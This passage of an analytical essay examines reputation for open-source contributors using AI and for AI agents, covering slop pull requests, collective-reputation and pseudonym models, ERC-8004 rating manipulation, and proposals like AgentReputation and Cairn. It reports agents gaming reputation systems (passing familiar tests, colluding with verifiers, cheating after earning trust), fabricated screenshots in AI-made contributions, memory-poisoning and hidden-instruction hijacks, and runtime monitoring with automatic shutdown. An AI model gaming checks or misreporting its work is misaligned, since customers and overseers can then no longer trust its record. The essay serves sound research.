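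Maintainers also use reviews to teach. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, lists the need for future maintainers among the reasons projects restrict AI, since contributors who rely on it may skip the learning and trust-building that prepare people for that role. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to enjoy correcting beginners' mistakes but now feels that "we are doing free work for robots to validate their code." The teaching purpose helps explain why Shambaugh could reject a change that might have made matplotlib slightly faster. Maintainers could have made the change themselves but had left it for someone who might learn from it.

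For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. The true total is probably higher, because many projects don't use such labels. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, though part of the increase may reflect the word's growing popularity. Projects accepted fewer than 1% of these pull requests, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours.

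The researchers also classified the reasons for marking or closing them. These are some of the most frequent, and a pull request can have several:

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 0 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 54 |
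| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |

Two projects supplied 42% of the pull requests and most of the pull requests that had no stated reason. The last row is the most direct example of how newcomers can come under suspicion. One project's automatic check flagged authors who had a new GitHub account or had copied an unusual number of projects in one day. Many careless AI users fit this description, but so does an enthusiastic beginner.

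### How newcomers inherit a bad name

In 1996 the economist Jean Tirole published a theory of collective reputation that explains how newcomers can suffer for their predecessors' conduct. In his model, each member of a group deals with a series of new partners, who see only part of that member's record and so judge the member partly by how the group behaves. Some members are always honest, some never are, and the rest are honest only when it benefits them. Partners would not need to judge by the group if they could see everyone's full record, and members would never benefit from honesty if partners could see none of it.

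Suppose that reviewing a contribution takes a maintainer an hour, and that a careful contribution saves the maintainer three hours of work while a careless one saves none. If a share s of contributions is careful, a review is worth 3s − 1 hours on average, so reviewing pays if s is above one third. Of the people who use AI to contribute, 10% are always careful, 20% never are, and 70% are careful only if it pays. A bad name can then develop and persist as follows:

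1. At first, maintainers review everything. Careful work gets accepted, so 80% of contributors are careful and a review gains 1.4 hours.
2. For a few months, new tools make careless work so easy that the middle 70% stop taking care. Only 10% of contributions are now careful, and a review loses 0.7 hours.
3. Maintainers start closing contributions from unfamiliar users of AI without reading them.
4. Each month, a fifth of the contributors leave and newcomers take their place. After a year, only 7% of the original contributors remain. But care brings newcomers no reward, so 70% of them don't bother either, and a review still loses 0.7 hours.

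The maintainers' distrust is now accurate, even though nearly everyone who caused it has left. A careful newcomer cannot change this alone, because maintainers close the newcomer's work without reading it, as they do everyone else's.

Trust can return if maintainers review everything again for long enough. In Tirole's theory, people who have cheated before have less reason to reform, because their record may catch up with them anyway. Suppose therefore that only contributors who arrive after the reopening respond to it:

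| Months since reopening | Share of careful contributions | Average value of a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.70 hours |
| 1 | 24% | −0.28 hours |
| 2 | 35% | +0.06 hours |
| 6 | 62% | +0.85 hours |

A project that gave up after one month would conclude that the experiment had failed. If only 5% of contributors left each month, it would take eight months for the benefits of reviews to outweigh the effort. Newcomers also have to believe the reopening will last, or they have little reason to build a good record.

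Unlike Tirole's contributors, many real ones have no lasting relationship to protect. Raskin and colleagues counted 1,074 authors, and the typical author had only one pull request marked as slop. A lifetime ban is a serious threat only to people who want to stay, and they are the ones a project would most like to keep.

The shock may not be temporary either, because AI tools will remain cheap. They also keep improving, which should raise the quality of contributions, but projects that closed to outsiders might stay closed even if their maintainers no longer thought outsiders' work was bad. Maintainers have these tools too, and Robles and German argue that once a maintainer can direct an agent to make a change, doing so may take less effort than reviewing a stranger's version.

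Afroz and colleagues come closest to testing how strangers now fare. They analysed more than two million pull requests and other posts from 294 projects, and used earlier trends to forecast what would have happened without the spread of AI-assisted contributions in 2025. The rate at which projects accepted pull requests from one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than forecast, the largest fall for any group. Collective reputation could explain this, but so could a decline in the quality of strangers' work, even if maintainers judged each contribution fairly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare work of equal quality from newcomers and established contributors.

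### Careful newcomers and honest ones

*We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026), published by Continue, a company that sells AI coding tools, warns that projects will end up accepting work only from developers they already know. It describes someone who did not know Ghostty's programming language but used AI to analyse crash reports. They contacted the maintainers first, explained what they didn't know and how they had used AI, and asked whether the reports would be welcome. Their work helped fix four crashes, and Hashimoto praised it. A rule against all use of AI would have excluded them. They would probably have got in under Vouch, since they did what it requires of newcomers. But they had to know that a conversation was expected, and a shy or inexperienced contributor may not know that.

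Robles and German see a risk that insiders who vouch for newcomers may reproduce the existing circle of contributors and, later, of maintainers, because people tend to form ties with others like themselves. A project that relies on a few maintainers and their agents can look healthy for years while nobody else learns enough to replace the maintainers.

Bevy, an open-source game engine project, tried to exclude AI-generated contributions completely and gave up. Bevy's *AI Policy* explains that reviewers could rarely prove that someone had used AI, so they had to either act on thin evidence or accept denials they couldn't check. They found they were punishing people for disclosing AI use rather than for using it. The project now allows some AI assistance with code if contributors disclose it and understand every line.

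Contributors can have a strong incentive to hide AI use. Suppose a project rejects every contribution whose author admits to using AI, and reviewers catch and ban one in five of those who hide it. If the others get their work accepted, hiding AI use is the better choice unless a ban is more than four times as bad for the contributor as an acceptance is good. A ban is almost never that bad for someone who plans to contribute only once. In Raskin and colleagues' data, 13.9% of authors disclosed their use of AI at the start and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the rest may not have used AI, since maintainers applied the label based on their own judgement, although only 4.1% of authors protested.

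*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) recommends judging each contribution by the evidence that comes with it, such as tests, known limitations and a named person who takes responsibility. A contributor's reputation still counts, but a trusted person may submit code that an agent wrote, and a stranger may have checked an agent's code carefully. This approach would give careful newcomers a chance before they have built a record. It would also require maintainers to examine evidence from strangers, and an agent can produce a convincing test report as easily as code. In a study by Afroz and colleagues, mentors reported screenshots of software features that did not exist.

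## Whether a reputation can attach to an AI agent

When a maintainer denounces someone in Vouch, the entry marks a username. This works if the username keeps referring to the same contributor, as it usually does for a person. An AI agent consists of parts that its operator can replace one at a time: a language model, written instructions (the prompt), tools, stored memory and an account. A counterpart that remembers "the agent" may be remembering any of these parts, or the company that runs it.

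### Overnight changes

Suppose a firm offers a bookkeeping agent called Tally on an online marketplace, where 400 customers have given it an average of 4.9 out of 5. A competitor's agent, Abacus, has lost clients' receipts and stands at 2.1. Either operator can do the following before morning:

| Change | Record under the name | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Tally gets a cheaper model | stays at 4.9 | may change |
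| Tally gets instructions to work faster | stays at 4.9 | may change |
| Tally's owner sells the account | stays at 4.9 | may change completely |
| Abacus returns as "Quill", otherwise identical | disappears | stays the same |

A customer who reads the ratings the next day will trust the wrong agent in up to three of the four cases and have no useful information in the fourth. The operator may not have intended the change, since model providers sometimes update a model without notice.

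### What a new name should cost

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) showed that free names harm even people who never misuse them. In its model, each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner every round. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up the full history of any name.

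Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because players can defect against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. If names are free, a player can defect, take a new name and defect again. When partners trust newcomers, this earns the player 2 per round instead of 1, so newcomers have to be worse off than veterans for cooperation to last.

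Let α be 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average. A veteran who defects gains 1 point at once and has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round. To deter this, starting again must cost at least 1/0.9 = 1.11 points. Friedman and Resnick's players achieve this by making newcomers pay dues: newcomers cooperate, and veterans defect against them in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer can then expect −0.05 in the first round and a veteran 1.06, which is just enough of a gap. The average payoff across all players is

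1 − α/(2 − α) = 0.947,

compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. It might seem kinder to distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. But with 1,000 players and a 1% error rate, the chance of a round without a single apparent cheat is about 0.004%.

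Real stakes vary more than this. If an established bookkeeping agent earns $2 more per job than an unknown one, and an unknown one needs 50 good jobs to become established, abandoning an established name costs $100 in lost earnings. An operator who could steal $80 from a client would therefore do better to stay honest, but if the theft were worth $500, it would do better to take the money and start again under a new name, ignoring any legal penalty. If the operator can also fake the 50 jobs by hiring its own agent, replacing the reputation costs only the transaction fees.

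An entry fee can replace the dues, but only if it is large enough to deter those who might cheat. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which some players care about money only a hundredth as much as the rest. With the numbers above, the fee would have to be about 111 points to deter these players. Ordinary players would then not join, because they can expect only about 10 points from their whole time in the game.

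Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person only one name per community, using a form of encrypted signature that prevents even the intermediary from learning which name each person has. This restores full cooperation without exposing anyone's identity. It works because people can be counted, but one person can run a thousand agents, so a limit of one name per agent would achieve nothing. The limit has to apply to the person or firm behind the agents.

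### The dissociative-identity argument

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents are the wrong kind of thing to have a reputation, so a better naming system would not be enough. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The rated party must persist over time, behave consistently enough for its past to predict its future, and deal with the same community repeatedly. Both the party and the community must remember what happened. Others must be able to observe the party's conduct and learn from what happens to offenders. Losing its good name must harm the party, and a new identity must be hard to acquire.

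People meet these conditions, according to Hu and colleagues, because they have bodies that last, suffer and cannot be cheaply copied. They identify four features of language-model agents that undermine them:

| Feature | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable parts | An operator swaps the model under the same name | Nobody can tell what earned the record |
| Changeable persona | Assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic | Past conduct predicts little |
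| Detachable memory | One attack planted false memories with 98.2% success | Punishment teaches no lasting lesson |
| Easy copying | An identical agent starts up in seconds | Exclusion fails |

Ratings can stay with an agent's name after its conduct changes, which Hu and colleagues call a credibility trap. They also describe other ways to exploit an agent's reputation. An attacker can study a trusted agent's answers to imitate it, then run a modified copy that benefits from the resemblance. An operator can complete thousands of small honest transactions in a few hours and then cheat on one large one. Someone who hijacks a well-rated agent with hidden instructions also gains its customers' trust.

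The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have tried holding each personality responsible, treating the personalities as mere symptoms, and holding the body responsible, but they haven't settled on an answer. Hu and colleagues point out that agents don't even have a shared body to hold responsible. The comparison is less persuasive than the engineering facts, because criminal courts have to decide who is guilty, whereas a customer choosing a bookkeeper only needs to predict how the books will turn out.

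The claim that the rated party must feel its punishment also seems too strong. In the chain-store models, a reputation works if customers update their beliefs and the firm cares about profit. A bad model can lose its users without anyone suffering. *CoopEval*'s simulated population became more cooperative in this way, although no model learned anything. Hu and colleagues make a similar concession about companies, whose reputations work because shareholders and managers bear the losses.

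Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator to account works for most of today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, since the person who takes the blame may have had little control over the result. In the extreme case, an agent has no operator, such as an abandoned agent that is still running or one that pays for its own computing. They give examples of such agents but don't estimate how common they are, and the case against operator accountability depends heavily on that number.

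Their alternative is to constrain agents in advance instead of rating them afterwards. It has three parts:

- Cryptographic proofs tie an agent's identity to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, and any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation.
- Monitoring software compares the agent's actions with its declared specification as they happen.
- If the agent deviates, the system restricts, isolates or shuts it down automatically.

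The first part still involves a reputation, but it defines "the same agent" much more strictly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how strict the definition should be. A bookkeeping agent's memory changes with every invoice, so if memory is part of the definition, the agent will always be a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's formula gives a rough idea of how much resets reduce payoffs. If every agent's record resets once in ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the average payoff is 0.947. If it resets once in five, the payoff falls to 0.889. Leaving memory out of the definition would avoid these resets, but an operator could then change the agent's behaviour by editing its notes without resetting its record.

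### ERC-8004: a public register

Other developers are building the records anyway. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can alter or delete entries. The standard went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026 and on two other networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It defines three registries:

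- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores clients' scores, with optional labels such as "uptime" and links to evidence.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who runs the same job again.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, an agent's number is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can also edit the linked file. The registry therefore permits every overnight change in Tally's table. In the specification's discussion thread, one developer objected that *ERC-8004* is fundamentally a registry of service endpoints (the addresses where software answers requests), not of agents.

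Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all registrations and feedback on the three networks up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
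| Reviewers who look coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for this by tracing where reviewers' wallets got their first funds, and flagged those with a common source. A common source is good circumstantial evidence, although a company might also fund wallets for unrelated customers.

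Manipulation is cheap because the contract's built-in summary is a plain average and the contract accepts almost any number as a score. Suppose an agent has 99 ratings averaging 95. A competitor who wants to lower its average to 50 can submit a single rating of

100 × 50 − 99 × 95 = −4,405.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but not ordinary ballot-stuffing. Ten perfect scores cost less than three cents on Base and would raise the average of an agent with ten existing ratings from 80 to 90.

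The standard's designers did not intend callers to rely on the raw average alone. They warn about fake reviewers in the specification, make callers choose whose ratings to include, and leave others to build better scoring systems. Xiong and colleagues found that the network of trusted reviewers this requires did not yet exist, and that nobody had launched the validation registry on the main networks. They did not measure whether false ratings had cost customers money. The sums at stake were small, with a median of $0.70 in payments per agent on Base.

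They recommend using medians, requiring evidence of a real transaction, making influence more expensive when more is at stake, and limiting influence per person or firm instead of per wallet. The per-person or per-firm limit matters most because the other measures are weak without it. An operator can hire its own agent from a second wallet, which produces a genuine payment, and get the money back minus fees.

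### Better records and how to game them

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system that records the type of work in each task an agent completes, the result, and how strictly it was checked, from an automatic scan to a hostile expert review. The system keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. A policy engine uses the relevant card to decide which jobs the agent may take, what data it may see and how much collateral it must deposit, which it can lose if it performs badly.

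In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus ten security audits that only automatic scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, all checked by experts. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher, but the cards favour the second for a security audit of financial software that handles $10 million.

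Nobody has yet deployed the AgentReputation design. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents and verifiers could collude, and that agents could learn to pass familiar tests without being competent. They suggest assigning verifiers at random and generating new tests. Collateral has the same problem as entry fees. An auditor that conceals a flaw to exploit it later might steal millions, and few honest newcomers could deposit that much.

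An agent can also build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out. Keeping a separate card for each type of task helps if the easy tasks are of a different type from the hard ones, but not if they are of the same type.

Good conduct that stops once the agent has earned trust is harder to prevent. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested for it with Cairn, a working service in which agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Cairn halves the weight of old ratings every three days. If n is the remaining weight of the evidence, its confidence is n/(n + 3), and a score with little evidence behind it moves towards 0.5, the value for an unknown agent. Here is what happens to an agent that receives 30 ratings of zero and then no more:

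| Days since the last rating | Remaining evidence | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 3.75 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

After about two weeks, the offender is almost indistinguishable from a newcomer. This benefits agents whose operators simply waited as much as agents whose operators fixed them.

In simulations, Cairn detected 95% of agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. As the evidence against them faded, other agents began using them again, got wrong answers again and flagged them again. A strict filter that sent no work to low-rated agents was worse at identifying liars, because agents without work received no new ratings. It scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 means perfect detection, compared with 0.94 when low-rated agents still got a little work. Cairn's scores were reliable only as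 long as most raters were honest, and where new names are free, an attacker can create enough raters to form a majority.

### Agent, model or operator

All of these systems are easier to cheat if nobody knows who is behind a name. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that where firms share a platform, any counterparty should be able to verify which person or organisation is responsible for each agent. Each firm would also sign the logs of what its agents did. A signature doesn't prove that a log is true, but it stops the firm from changing its account later. Nobody can impose such rules on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent there as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems.

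Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, want records of who authorised an agent, how it was configured and who modified it. They also consider who should pay when it does harm. If the firms that deploy agents bear full responsibility, they will adopt agents cautiously. If platforms bear it, they may restrict what agents can do. If nobody knows who bears it, some firms will delay adoption and some victims will get no compensation. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go further and propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run but people own, so that there is always an owner and some property to claim against. But firms can also change names. A shell company costs more than a wallet, but an operator planning a large enough fraud will pay for one.

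One reason to rate each agent separately is that two agents from the same firm, running on the same model, can behave very differently if their instructions and tools differ. But there is also a case for rating the model, because many agents share the same one. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents relied on three model families, so a flaw in one could affect thousands of products at once. Rating the operator makes the most sense when the purpose is deterrence, because the operator chooses the model and instructions and loses money when customers leave.

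Researchers could test which record best predicts conduct by following agents as their models, names and configurations change. If Tally's error rate jumps to that of its new model, customers should look at the model's record. If a firm's agents keep making the same kinds of mistakes under different models and names, the firm's record is the better guide. If errors are stable only while the whole configuration stays the same, Hu and colleagues are right that a record should end when the configuration changes. To test deterrence, a marketplace could randomly assign firms to have complaints shown either on the page of the agent concerned or on the pages of all their agents, then compare how quickly the firms fix the problem.

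The choice also determines what a new agent inherits. If the record belongs to the account, a replacement model may start work with a customer who stopped trusting the name a year ago. If that customer plays grim trigger, as in the opening example, an agent that doesn't know about the lost trust and cooperates earns 0 per round when it could have earned 1. Inherited trust is even riskier. If the old version promised a client never to contact its suppliers directly and the new one has no note of the promise, one friendly email to a supplier can end the relationship.

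If counterparts attach a reputation to the model, they judge an agent by what other operators' agents on the same model have done, much as people judge careful newcomers by their group's collective reputation. The agent may then meet hostility that no memory of its own dealings could explain. If they attach the reputation to the operator, it rests with the one party that can usually keep records of past dealings. The operator can tell a new version of the agent which customers it has offended and what it has promised them, though it may prefer to leave out the complaints it never resolved.
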